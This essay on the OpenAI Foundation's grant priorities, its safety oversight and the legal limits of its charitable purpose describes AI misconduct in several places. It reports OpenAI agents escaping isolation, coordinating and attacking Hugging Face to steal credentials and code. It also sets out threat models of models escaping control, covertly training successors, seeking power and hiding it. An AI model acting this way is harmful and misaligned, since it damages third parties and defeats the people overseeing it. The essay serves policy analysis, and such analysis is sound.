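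The Foundation wants a "founding grantmaker" who can judge existing proposals, decide which organizations "should exist", and find people to start them. The board would still approve the grants. The new officer would report "for the moment" to Lennart Heim, who directs a different team. This suggests that model safety had no head of its own. The copy of the advertisement on data.org's jobs page, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, gives a deadline of 30 September 2026, six months after Taylor announced model safety as one of the program's areas.

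The Foundation was probably still at an early stage with model safety grants that autumn. It was seeking a director for formal methods, part of its cybersecurity work, at a salary of at least $300,000, and a program officer for model safety at up to $300,000. This is a small sign that the cybersecurity work had the more senior role, though the Foundation may have planned to hire a model safety director later.

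Heim's team would supply what the Foundation calls AI resources, meaning work that AI systems can do for its grantees. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources* describes the team's main hypothesis as "increasingly capable AI can be directed at the challenges it creates." A small safety group might run a thousand copies of one model to search for ways that another model cheats. That could let a grant produce much more research, but relying on AI for alignment research would be risky because a misaligned model might hide the behavior it was supposed to find.

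In the two advertisements outside model safety, the Foundation is also franker about the future than in its public announcements. The one for formal methods mentions "recursive AI self-improvement on the near horizon", meaning AI systems that build better AI systems, which then do the same. Applicants for the AI resources role are asked to take seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive soon. At least some of the people designing the program evidently have the same dangers in mind as its critics.

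### Does the Foundation prioritize safety?

Narrowly defined, AI safety means alignment research, independent testing and AI governance research that aim to prevent severe harm. A wider definition includes any work that reduces harm from AI, even if the harm is mild or the work doesn't involve AI models. The table applies both definitions to what the Foundation funds or plans to fund.

| Work | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
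|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and independent testing of models | Yes, if aimed at severe harm | Yes |
| Mathematically verified software | Only where it helps contain or constrain AI systems | Yes |
| Security for hospitals and utilities | No | Yes |
| Detecting and resisting pandemics | No | Yes |
| AI's effects on young people | Mostly no | Yes |
| AI's effects on jobs | No | Yes |

Governance research belongs in the narrow definition of safety, but Zaremba's four areas include little of it beyond industry standards. The gap may be closing, since the OpenAI Foundation has advertised for a director of AI verification. Verification usually means finding ways to check whether companies or countries are following rules on AI.

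The Foundation doesn't describe the program's limits consistently. Zaremba's essay leaves AI's economic effects to a separate program, but the job advertisements list "the future of the economy" among the resilience team's subjects. The Foundation's home page says the program supports technical solutions for "maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks." Taken literally, that would include using AI to design an Alzheimer's drug.

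If safety is defined broadly to include AI resilience and the jobs program, it is the Foundation's top priority. Those two account for 47 percent of the money announced for specific programs, well above the share for life sciences.

Safety in the narrow sense of model safety gets the least of the Foundation's announced funding. If SecureBio's grant came out of the first $130 million for resilience, at most about $113 million remained for model safety. That would be 14 percent of the total, less than the Foundation announced for jobs, life sciences or communities. The real share is presumably lower, because the resilience money must also cover cybersecurity and research on young people. Grants the Foundation has not announced could change these figures.

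The case for putting safety first depends on the danger of a catastrophe, and neither definition quite fits it. A pandemic engineered with AI's help could kill millions of people, so biosecurity should count as safety even though it involves no research on AI models. By the same standard, most research on teenagers and chatbots should not count. But even if the entire resilience program counted, it would be the smallest of the four programs. On the announced figures, the Foundation can claim to put safety first only if it counts the money for jobs as safety spending.

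### A label that covers too much

Mowshowitz criticized the program in *AI #161 Part 2* (2026), soon after Taylor announced its first areas. He complained that model safety came last on the list. He also thought Altman's warning that very capable models would cause "complex emergent effects across society" avoided saying that AI might kill everyone. He would have welcomed the health grants if the Foundation had also been spending heavily on AI safety.

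The order of a list is weak evidence, and Zaremba had written publicly that existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, "have to be taken seriously". The label's breadth, which Mowshowitz had already criticized in 2025, is a bigger problem. The board could spend 95 percent of the resilience budget on software security and studies of schoolchildren and still truthfully say that it had spent billions on AI resilience. It would be tempted to do so because parents and politicians already care about those subjects. A grantmaker can also count the utilities that installed better software, but not the AI catastrophes it prevented.

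Mowshowitz also quoted an exchange about whether good grants could make things worse. The journalist Kelsey Piper had never expected the Foundation to fund any safety research. She disliked the idea that, because doing good made OpenAI harder to criticize, it was worse than doing something useless. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that an AI company trying to win over its opponents would naturally offer them "genuinely good things".

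Piper is right about individual grants. Detecting a pandemic 11 days sooner is valuable even if OpenAI hopes to gain some goodwill from it. Habryka's concern applies to the budget as a whole, because people who see a long list of good resilience grants may stop asking how much went to alignment. The Foundation could address much of that concern by reporting its spending on each of the four areas.

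### Defenses against a runaway model

Even a well-funded resilience program might do little against a model that escaped human control. Air filters help only if the model uses a disease as a weapon. A system much more capable than people could exploit whatever its opponents had failed to protect, perhaps by bribing officials or persuading a government to give it more power. A model that did most of an AI company's research could also secretly train its successor to share its goals, which better hospital security would not prevent.

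Supporters of resilience can reply that the same defenses work against both human and AI attackers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and according to SecureBio, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed within a single month that their models had compromised other companies' systems during security tests. A model needs a flaw to break into a computer, just as a criminal does, so fixing the flaw stops both. The formal methods program also covers the computers that run advanced AI, so it might help prevent a model from escaping.

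This reply is convincing for models like today's, which people can still catch and shut down. It weakens as models improve, because a more capable system can find routes that defenders never considered. Resilience could give researchers more time to work on alignment, but only if someone funds that work.

Better defenses could also make AI companies more willing to release risky models. The effect is probably small for a system like SecureBio's, which would detect an outbreak only after it had begun. It could matter more if governments accepted the Foundation's grants as a reason not to regulate.

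Another reply is that companies already pay for alignment, so the Foundation should concentrate on what they neglect. Zaremba acknowledges that they invest "substantial resources" in model safety. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company itself invests heavily in alignment, and announces $7.5 million for a global fund that supports outside researchers. In November 2026 OpenAI also began letting four outside groups assess its models, safeguards and monitoring on site, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

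But the company pays for the other areas as well. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers trusted developers sponsored access to a biology model for work on early detection and pandemic preparedness. The $1 billion for cyberdefense is 133 times the company's grant to the alignment fund, though this comparison leaves out OpenAI's internal spending on alignment, which could be far larger. If company funding were a reason for the Foundation to stay out of an area, it would also apply to much of the cybersecurity work.

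Zaremba thinks model safety is important enough to need independent institutions too, so he doesn't conclude that the Foundation should leave it to the companies. Paul Christiano gave another reason for more work when he joined the Foundation's board. After years of company spending, he said, "alignment remains a difficult technical problem".

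## The case for leaving safety to OpenAI's own budget and board

OpenAI Group builds the models and earns money from them, so it seems natural that it should also pay to make them safe, as drug companies pay for their own safety trials. Some critics who accept this conclude that the Foundation can spend its fortune on other causes and should do so much faster. Others conclude that the Foundation's grants matter far less than its power over the company, and worry that the grants distract people from that power.

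Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, divided the work in a similar way when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes him describing the company as the part that "does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The campaign found this worrying because the nonprofit is supposed to make sure the company does its job.

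### Tens of billions a year

In March 2026, days after the Foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year, a post titled *$1 billion is not enough* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money and time. The post said that alignment was the company's job, and that the Foundation should insist the company do it but shouldn't need to pay for it separately. It also said the Foundation should give away tens of billions of dollars of its own money a year.

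The argument for giving money away quickly assumes that OpenAI's expectations are right. If AI keeps improving gradually, OpenAI's shares will probably rise by much more than 5 percent a year, so a Foundation that gives away 1 percent a year will get richer. If OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world, the Foundation will be richer still, but its grants will hardly matter, because AI will have solved most problems or killed everyone. And if AI valuations crash, the Foundation will lose money that it could have given away.

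One commenter replied that many grantees would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 now. The writer answered that if the shares grew a hundredfold in six years, $150 billion would become $15 trillion, and giving away $20 billion a year would use up only about 13 percent of that. The figure is actually between 11 and 25 percent, depending on whether the Foundation gives at the end or the start of each year. The Foundation would still be enormously rich, but this doesn't quite answer the commenter, because the $120 billion given away early would otherwise have grown to at least $1.7 trillion, which might do more good. The writer's better answer was that a charity struggling to spend $20 billion well would struggle much more with trillions.

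The commenter's example also assumes the growth will happen. If investors were confident OpenAI's shares would rise a hundredfold, they would already be paying far more for them.

The writer named several recipients that could use the money soon. GiveWell recommends charities that save lives cheaply, and GiveDirectly gives cash to very poor people. The writer thought these two could take a total of $2 billion to $3 billion immediately. Coefficient Giving now helps other donors give large sums, so it could take more. The Foundation could also review the more than $20 billion of projects that lost funding from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and pay for the best half.

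None of this has much to do with AGI, and whether the Foundation's charitable purpose permits it is a legal question, though there is a reasonable argument that it does. If AGI makes OpenAI's shareholders very rich, giving much of that wealth to the world's poorest people would be a fairly literal way to make AGI benefit all of humanity.

### Can anyone give away money that fast?

On LessWrong, where the writer also posted the argument, one critic agreed that $1 billion showed a lack of seriousness but thought that giving away $10 billion productively was close to impossible. Good data on what charities achieve is scarce, and few people can make sense of it. A new foundation can't easily hire those people, because recognizing them takes some of the same skill. Billions of dollars would also attract fraud.

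A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed to the record of Coefficient Giving, which directed a little over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025 and first directed more than $1 billion in a single year in 2025. By that standard, $1 billion in a new foundation's first year is ambitious. The commenter suggested a public target instead, such as giving 5 percent of assets a year by 2028.

The writer replied that the Foundation could hire people with track records, as it had done with Jacob Trefethen. The writer thought Coefficient Giving had spent slowly mainly because its chief donor didn't want to spend faster, so its record is weak evidence of how much money good projects could absorb. Keeping fraud below 0.1 percent would be far more than 100 times as hard as keeping it below 10 percent, and wouldn't be worth the delay. If the Foundation gave away $10 billion and lost a tenth of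 it to fraud, the remaining $9 billion would still be nine times what it promised for its first year.

The critic's doubts apply much more to some causes than to others. Giving another 100,000 poor families the same amount of cash takes honest staff and a working payment system but little judgment, while assessing 100 new proposals for medical research takes a lot. Both sides agreed that it is hard to give quickly in AI safety, and the critic feared that a flood of money would fill the field with fraud and mediocre work. A Foundation that cared mainly about speed would therefore send most of its money to global health and poverty, and would rely on OpenAI Group for alignment.

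### Do the grants distract from the company?

Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world’s richest charities. Now what?* reported in March 2026 that critics saw the donations as a distraction. The article described the Foundation's other job as being the company's moral compass. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity told Vox that the two bodies were "never going to make a decision that is bad for the company."

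She went further in a Vox interview later that month, *The contradiction at the heart of OpenAI* (2026). Her mother is dying of Alzheimer's, and she hopes AI will help find a treatment. But she asked what would happen if researchers with a Foundation grant found that Anthropic's models were better at discovering drugs than OpenAI's. She compared research funded by the Foundation to nicotine studies paid for by tobacco companies. She expected the Foundation to act much as she believes Google's charitable arm does, giving to "innocuous groups" and never undercutting the company.

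Critics have made the same complaint about OpenAI's safety grants. When OpenAI offered $2 million in late 2025 for research on AI's harms, some critics called the offer "grantwashing", The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. They thought small grants could give researchers a conflict of interest without addressing the biggest risks. So moving money from Alzheimer's to AI safety wouldn't satisfy these critics.

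Some evidence suggests that the Foundation has given grants more attention than oversight. By September 2026 it had hired several people to make grants, but Not For Private Gain found no public sign of anyone hired to help it oversee the company. That doesn't prove the grants caused the neglect. The Foundation can easily afford to do both, and a board unwilling to restrain the company wouldn't start just because it had stopped funding Alzheimer's research. Bracy's own remedy is an independent board, which would improve both the grants and the oversight.

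### What the Foundation can make the company do

The Foundation controls the company's board through its Class N shares, so it could replace directors who neglected safety with people who would spend more on it. It doesn't need its fortune to do this, which supports the argument for giving money away quickly.

The Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk tests, or allow it on condition that OpenAI first reduces a particular risk. In November 2025 its members were Zico Kolter, who studies machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; Paul Nakasone, a retired general with experience in cybersecurity; and Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony. Sam Altman had already stepped down from the committee.

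The company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but this rule still allows some arguments that favor shareholders. Suppose a new model would earn $500 million a month and the committee wants two more months of testing. The directors can't object that shareholders would lose $1 billion, but they could still argue that OpenAI needs the money to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that falling behind would be bad for humanity.

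It is unclear how much counts as safety and security. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the company's articles of incorporation don't define the phrase. According to Not For Private Gain, the attorneys general take the phrase to include everything the committee's members do and decide. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write that analysis, told 80,000 Hours that the committee could arguably decide for itself what falls within its authority. If he is right, the committee could probably stop a dangerous training run as well as a release. But the document that sets out the committee's powers is not public, and OpenAI has not explained how it interprets them. Not For Private Gain also wants OpenAI to confirm that the committee will keep its rights after the company lists its shares.

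### How the committee has used its power

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is evidence that the Foundation does sometimes inconvenience the company, though it would be stronger if anyone outside OpenAI knew which models were delayed and for how long.

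The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is evidence against leaving safety to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's September update says that about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they stole credentials and copied private code. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests the agents were running, but advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models had carried out the attack.

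OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. If it didn't, its power to stop releases was useless, because the models did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them and nobody had asked the committee to approve a release. A committee that only sees a model shortly before release will miss dangers that arise during testing.

OpenAI's written policies have a similar weakness. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe to release, also covers models that only OpenAI's staff use. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, but that framework mostly covers models released to the public. After the incident, OpenAI said it would strengthen the Preparedness Framework and that the committee would oversee the company's investigation.

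### Paul Christiano joins the board

The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee on 9 September 2026. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the American government's center for testing AI models. The Foundation announced that he would take no part in that center's work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations. He attends meetings of the company's board but has no vote.

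In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years. He called these rough statements of belief. He thinks AI systems may soon do AI research without human help, and that each improvement would then produce better AI researchers. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence for good if they build it without better alignment, and thinks most people could die.

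He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it a lot if it "rises to the occasion". His statement is entirely about oversight and doesn't mention grants. This somewhat supports the view that control matters more than grants, since he knows the field well and could have advised a grantmaker instead.

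By November he was more worried. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thought the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security, which might take six to 12 months. Otherwise a rival could steal the methods and get ahead just when careful developers needed to slow down. He spoke as a private citizen and admitted that few people shared his view.

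The *OpenAI Report Card* called his appointment the bare minimum. The appointment met a requirement for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, about six weeks before the deadline and soon after the Hugging Face incident embarrassed the company. The criticism of the timing may be right, but OpenAI could easily have met the requirement with someone less outspoken.

But he can't do much alone. If none of the four earlier members has left, the committee now has five members, three of whom also sit on the company's board. Assuming it decides by majority, Christiano and Kolter would need to persuade one of those three. Pausing work on algorithms would also go well beyond delaying a release, so it would test the limits of the committee's authority.

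### Would the company pay for enough?

The Foundation has a good financial reason to make the company pay for safety research. If OpenAI Group spends an extra $1 billion on alignment and gets nothing back, its shares should lose roughly $1 billion in value. The Foundation owns about 26 percent of them, so it would lose about $260 million, and Microsoft, employees and other investors would bear the remaining $740 million. If the Foundation funded the same research with grants, it would bear the whole cost.

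Not For Private Gain gives an example of the Foundation paying when the company could have. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also joined, apparently with company funds.

However, a company has weak reasons to pay for enough safety research. Suppose a research program would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people by one in 10,000. On average, that saves 1,000 lives. Shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion in the disaster, so the program is worth at most $100 million to them. If the public values each life at $10 million, the program is worth $10 billion to the public, or 100 times as much. The company's rivals would also benefit from any methods it published, without paying for them.

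The rule that directors consider only the mission should correct this, because it requires them to count all 1,000 lives. But the rule applies to safety and security decisions, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the size of the alignment budget is one of them. Directors may also worry that a rival would overtake OpenAI if it spent too much on alignment. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the company has dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. This doesn't prove that spending fell, since team members can be moved to similar work elsewhere, but it does suggest that a charity relying on the company's safety work should check that the work is happening.

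Even a generous company budget would leave gaps. Not For Private Gain points out that the mission concerns AGI no matter who builds it. The Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model, but it has no power over Google, Meta or a laboratory in China. Christiano thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level will take coordination within and between countries. OpenAI might pay for research on how to coordinate, but other companies and governments would have good reason to distrust proposals from a competitor. An independent group with a Foundation grant would be somewhat more credible.

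### Evidence the board can trust

The board also needs evidence that doesn't come from the managers it oversees. A committee of part-time directors can't read thousands of test logs. If managers say a model is safe, the directors can either accept that or delay the release without knowing what to look for. The Hugging Face incident was worse than managers hiding bad news, because for a week the company itself didn't know what its models had done.

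Whitmer thought the Foundation's right to free help from the company could in theory let the committee order OpenAI's engineers to work for it. Those engineers would understand the systems better than most outsiders. But they would return to their old managers afterward, which might discourage them from reporting problems that would delay a product. That is another reason for the committee to have its own permanent staff.

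In November 2026, OpenAI also let in four outside groups to assess its models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its rules for them cover conflicts of interest, disputes and what they may publish. This supports the view that the company can arrange its own scrutiny without the Foundation's money. But the program is a pilot, and future managers could end it if the findings became inconvenient. The committee could prevent that by refusing to approve any new model that outsiders hadn't examined.

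## Does the charitable purpose legally limit the choice of causes?

The OpenAI Foundation's directors have a lot of legal freedom to choose causes, but they may spend its money only on the purpose in its certificate of incorporation, the document that created the charity under Delaware law. That purpose easily covers alignment research and almost certainly covers a good deal of medical research. It probably doesn't cover every grant that would do some good, and it doesn't set how much each cause should get.

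### How the purpose has changed

OpenAI filed its first certificate of incorporation on 8 December 2015 and included a copy in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it submitted to California's charity regulator. The certificate gives OpenAI the "specific purpose" to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence." The technology was to benefit the public, and OpenAI would seek to make it open source "when applicable". The purpose doesn't mention AGI, safety or all of humanity.

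OpenAI amended the certificate on 23 April 2020, according to Not For Private Gain (2025). The new purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The clause that Rob Wiblin read on his podcast also lets the nonprofit support the safe development of the technology and the distribution of its "associated benefits". That phrase is the best textual support for the health program, since a cure that AI helped to find is arguably one of those benefits.

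The 2020 amendment broadened the purpose to cover almost anything that makes AGI turn out well for people. Under the 2015 wording, OpenAI would have struggled to justify a program to retrain workers, because retraining isn't AI technology. The amendment also narrowed the purpose to AGI, while the 2015 wording covered any kind of AI.

The recapitalization left the 2020 purpose in place. In their *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the California Attorney General and OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit's mission would remain "as currently codified" in the certificate. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no change to the mission.

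Some statements of the purpose are looser, and like the mission lines on OpenAI's tax returns, they don't amend the certificate. The OpenAI Foundation's recruiting notice describes it as "dedicated to ensuring AI benefits all of humanity", without the word "general". Even the Delaware Department of Justice wrote that OpenAI had the AGI mission from its incorporation in 2015, which doesn't match the original certificate.

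### How the purpose binds the money

A charity is legally bound to its stated purpose because it received donations and tax breaks for promising to serve it. It also has no owners who could change that purpose at will, as a company's owners can change its business. OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation "irrevocably dedicated" its property to its stated purposes.

California courts treat a charity's assets as if it held them in trust. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) cites *Lynch v. Spilman*, a 1967 decision, for the rule that a nonprofit organized for charitable purposes must use all its assets for those purposes. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) answers that *Lynch* concerned a nonprofit accused of giving its assets to its own members for nothing. That distinction is fair in a dispute about restructuring,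 but less useful in one about grants, where the issue is whether the money is used for the charity's purpose.

A closer precedent is *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, which a California appeals court decided in 1977. A nonprofit that ran a hospital in Los Angeles wanted to lease it out and spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The court held that the nonprofit could not abandon its hospital for the clinics, even though they were also charitable and medical. Someone who thinks the OpenAI Foundation is drifting away from AGI could make a similar argument, but it would be harder to make because "operate a hospital" is a much narrower purpose than making sure a technology benefits everyone.

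The main Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 dispute over a family foundation. The state's supreme court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets." As Not For Private Gain emphasizes, the court added that any action posing a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals exceeds the charity's legal powers. OpenAI's lawyers have left open whether Delaware or California law would govern a dispute, but both states hold a charity to its stated purpose.

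The directors also have duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty means putting the charity's purpose ahead of their own interests and OpenAI Group's. Care means informing themselves before they decide. A director who votes for a $50 million grant should know what the money will pay for and how that serves the purpose.

### How far courts defer to the board

Judges rarely overrule a charity's directors about the best way to pursue its purpose. In *Oberly*, the court held that judges can't second-guess the wisdom of a charity's valid decisions any more than they can second-guess a business's. Suppose the directors choose an Alzheimer's project over an alignment laboratory after reading good proposals for both. A judge who would have picked the laboratory still has to leave the decision alone if the Alzheimer's project falls within the charity's purpose.

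Courts defer less on what the purpose means, because that is a legal question. Judges in Delaware and California read a certificate much as they read a contract. According to Not For Private Gain, Delaware judges follow the plain meaning and consider outside evidence only if the words are ambiguous, while California judges admit such evidence more readily. "Benefits all of humanity" is vague enough that a judge in either state might look at what OpenAI has said and done.

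The evidence supports both sides. Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that each director had to further the mission of "safe AGI that is broadly beneficial", which supports the view that safety comes first. In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI said its charitable work since its founding had included a study of basic income, economic research, education programs and support for other charities. This supports a broad reading only weakly, because a charity can't widen its purpose just by spending outside it for a few years without anyone suing.

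Deference also weakens when directors have a conflict of interest. The 2016 bylaws, which OpenAI attached to its registration form, cover contracts between the nonprofit and any organization that shares a director with it. Such a contract is safe if a majority of the disinterested directors approve it after full disclosure, or if it is fair to the charity. If the rule is still in force, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano might be the only directors who could approve a deal with OpenAI Group this way, because the two boards overlap so much. The bylaws have certainly changed in some respects, since the 2016 version allowed at most seven directors and the board is now larger.

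### Changing the purpose

Under the 2016 bylaws, only the nonprofit's members voted on changes to the certificate, and the directors were the only members. So no outside group of donors or users could block an amendment.

Changing a charity's stated purpose doesn't necessarily let it use its existing assets for the new purpose. Traditionally, it has to ask a court for permission, and the attorney general takes part. The court applies a doctrine called cy pres, from the French for "as near as possible", which allows a similar purpose if the original one has become impossible or impractical. If a disease dies out, for example, a charity devoted to curing it might turn to a related disease. States differ over how strictly they apply this doctrine to charitable corporations, as opposed to trusts.

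The rule about assets received before an amendment could matter here because the Foundation's fortune began before the 2020 amendment. The nonprofit received assets under the 2015 certificate, moved them to its for-profit arm in 2019 in return for a stake, and later exchanged its interests for OpenAI Group stock. A strict lawyer could therefore argue that the 2015 purpose, funding AI technology, still governs most of the $167 billion. Under that reading, alignment research would easily qualify and a dataset for training medical AI might, but a cash grant to a congregation would not.

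That argument would be hard to win. Both attorneys general reviewed OpenAI's plans for about a year and then accepted the current mission, so they seem unlikely to sue to enforce the earlier one.

The California Attorney General must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission. The agreement has no matching rule for the Foundation's own purpose, but it requires the two missions to be identical. Changing the Foundation's should therefore mean changing the company's too, so the Attorney General would probably hear about it.

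### Federal tax law

To keep its tax exemption, a charity must operate for purposes that federal law recognizes. Relieving poverty, promoting health, advancing science and educating people all qualify. The law doesn't rank these purposes, so the tax authorities have no reason to prefer an AI alignment lab to a food bank.

The tax exemption rules are a weaker limit than the purpose in the OpenAI Foundation's certificate. A grant for opera could be acceptable to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and still fall outside that purpose. State officials enforce the purpose, while the IRS decides on the exemption. California's justice department made the same distinction in April 2025, when it told Elon Musk that questions about OpenAI's tax status were for the IRS.

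Tax law restricts how the Foundation pursues a cause. The Foundation can't give money for the private benefit of insiders, so a grant to collect patient data for OpenAI's exclusive use would be hard to justify. It also can't support candidates for office, and lobbying can't be a substantial part of its work. The lobbying rule affects AI safety more than food banks. The Foundation can pay a governance group to study how to regulate dangerous models, but it has to be more careful if the group wants to use the money to lobby Congress for a bill.

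### What the attorneys general required

In October 2025, the attorneys general secured detailed promises about safety but almost none about grants. The closest term in the California Attorney General's agreement requires the board to make the nonprofit "carry out its charitable purpose in accordance with its Certificate of Incorporation." The directors already had that duty, but the term also lets California enforce it as a contract. The agreement doesn't mention medicine, alignment research or a minimum amount of giving.

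| | Safety decisions | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| What the directors may consider | OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission | The Foundation's directors must further the mission, with ordinary duties of loyalty and care |
| Power to stop a decision | The Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release | The agreement gives nobody outside the board a veto |
| Notice to California | Before any material change to the committee's authority | None for particular grants or programs |

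The paragraph containing the grantmaking term also notes that the nonprofit holds charitable assets in California, "which benefit the People of California." Not For Private Gain summarizes this as holding the assets "for the benefit of Californians", which is stronger than the original wording. The original sentence describes the assets and doesn't require the Foundation to spend them in the state. Such a requirement would fit badly with a duty to all of humanity.

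The Delaware attorney general issued a separate statement of no objection. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary lists terms on control, safety and access to OpenAI's technology, but none on the choice of causes. Both sides of the argument can still quote it. The department refers to the nonprofit's "public safety mission" and wants that mission to have "primacy". But Attorney General Kathy Jennings also hoped the reforms would help AI benefit people by "accelerating advances in scientific and medical research". It would be awkward for her office to argue later that medical research is unrelated to the mission.

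The company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. That rule doesn't require the Foundation's directors to put safety first in the grant budget, or stop them from funding other things, such as microscopes.

### Who can enforce the purpose

Everyone is a beneficiary of the Foundation, but hardly anyone can sue it. If every beneficiary could challenge every grant in court, the Foundation would spend much of its money on lawyers, so Delaware law has the state's attorney general represent them instead. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, and can take disputes over the October 2025 agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

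California law also lets a director sue over a breach of charitable trust, although it is less certain to apply to OpenAI, which is incorporated in Delaware. Christiano or Kolter might therefore be able to sue when an outside critic could not. A safety group whose proposal the board turned down would have almost no chance, because the 2016 bylaws gave the board "absolute discretion" to refuse a grant.

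A private person can also sue on the state's behalf if the attorney general grants them "relator" status. California refused Musk's application for that status. He also sued in his own name in federal court, arguing that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust he had helped fund with $38 million.

That lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, has settled very little about the charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer correctly told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Musk said he would appeal.

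Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust. That argument could matter in later cases, but even if it is right, it affects only what donors can demand. The directors would still have to follow the certificate.

The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that an appeal will depend on a narrow point, such as when a reasonable person should have noticed that OpenAI had changed. It also suggests that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private people to enforce a charity's purpose. The deadline that defeated Musk wouldn't protect a grant the Foundation made next year, because the time limit for challenging that grant would start when it was made. California also gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach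 of charitable trust.

Enforcement therefore depends mostly on two elected officials and their staffs. In *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, nonprofit law scholars Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz warned that under the structure OpenAI had before the recapitalization, the for-profit business could come to dominate the charity. They called it "imperative that some government authority remain alert."

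The charitable purpose may limit the board least when it gives to popular causes, because an attorney general has much more reason to sue over a dangerous model than over a grant that voters like. Not For Private Gain quotes Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as saying her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". But if the Foundation gave $10 million to food banks in Los Angeles, few Californian voters would want the state to get the money back.

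### An alignment grant

Suppose the Foundation gives $10 million to a university laboratory that studies how to stop AI systems from deceiving people. The best argument that this grant falls within the purpose is that the Foundation can't ensure AGI benefits humanity if AGI deceives the people in charge of it, and that the certificate expressly allows support for safe development. OpenAI's Charter also promises to spread safety research, which supports funding outsiders as well as OpenAI's own staff. The grant would even fit the 2015 purpose, because it pays for research on AI technology.

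The best argument that the law forbids the grant is that OpenAI's business could benefit from it. Customers pay more for a model that reliably does what they ask, and alignment research helped turn early language models into products like ChatGPT. If the laboratory shared its results only with OpenAI, the grant would look more like a subsidy for the company than charity. Publishing the results would answer most of this objection, so it is a good reason to attach conditions to the grant but a poor reason to think the law forbids it.

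### An open dataset for Alzheimer's

The best argument for an open Alzheimer's dataset is that even a very capable AI would need the measurements, which is also the reasoning behind the Foundation's other data grants. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Foundation described its aim as enabling "the use of AI to find solutions", and an open dataset does that quite directly.

But scientists would want the same data even if nobody ever built AGI, and they could analyze much of it with ordinary statistics. *Not For Private Gain* argued in April 2025 that a foundation for health care, education and science "would not advance OpenAI's specific charitable purpose". Its analogy was a nonprofit with a mission to make nuclear technology safe and beneficial that sells its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

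The comparison is a strong objection to selling control, as was then proposed, but a weaker one to a nonprofit that keeps control and also funds medical research. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain itself described life sciences as one of several grantmaking areas "aligned" with the mission. A court would very probably allow the dataset, especially if the board had recorded why AI researchers needed it.

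### An unrestricted grant to a food bank

The OpenAI Foundation's unrestricted community grants averaged about $195,000 in December 2025. If a food bank received one, the best argument that the grant served the charitable purpose would be that some of the food bank's clients may lose their jobs to AI, and that secure funding would let it spare someone to learn how AI could predict demand or plan deliveries. The directors could also cite the Foundation's view that grantees know their own work best.

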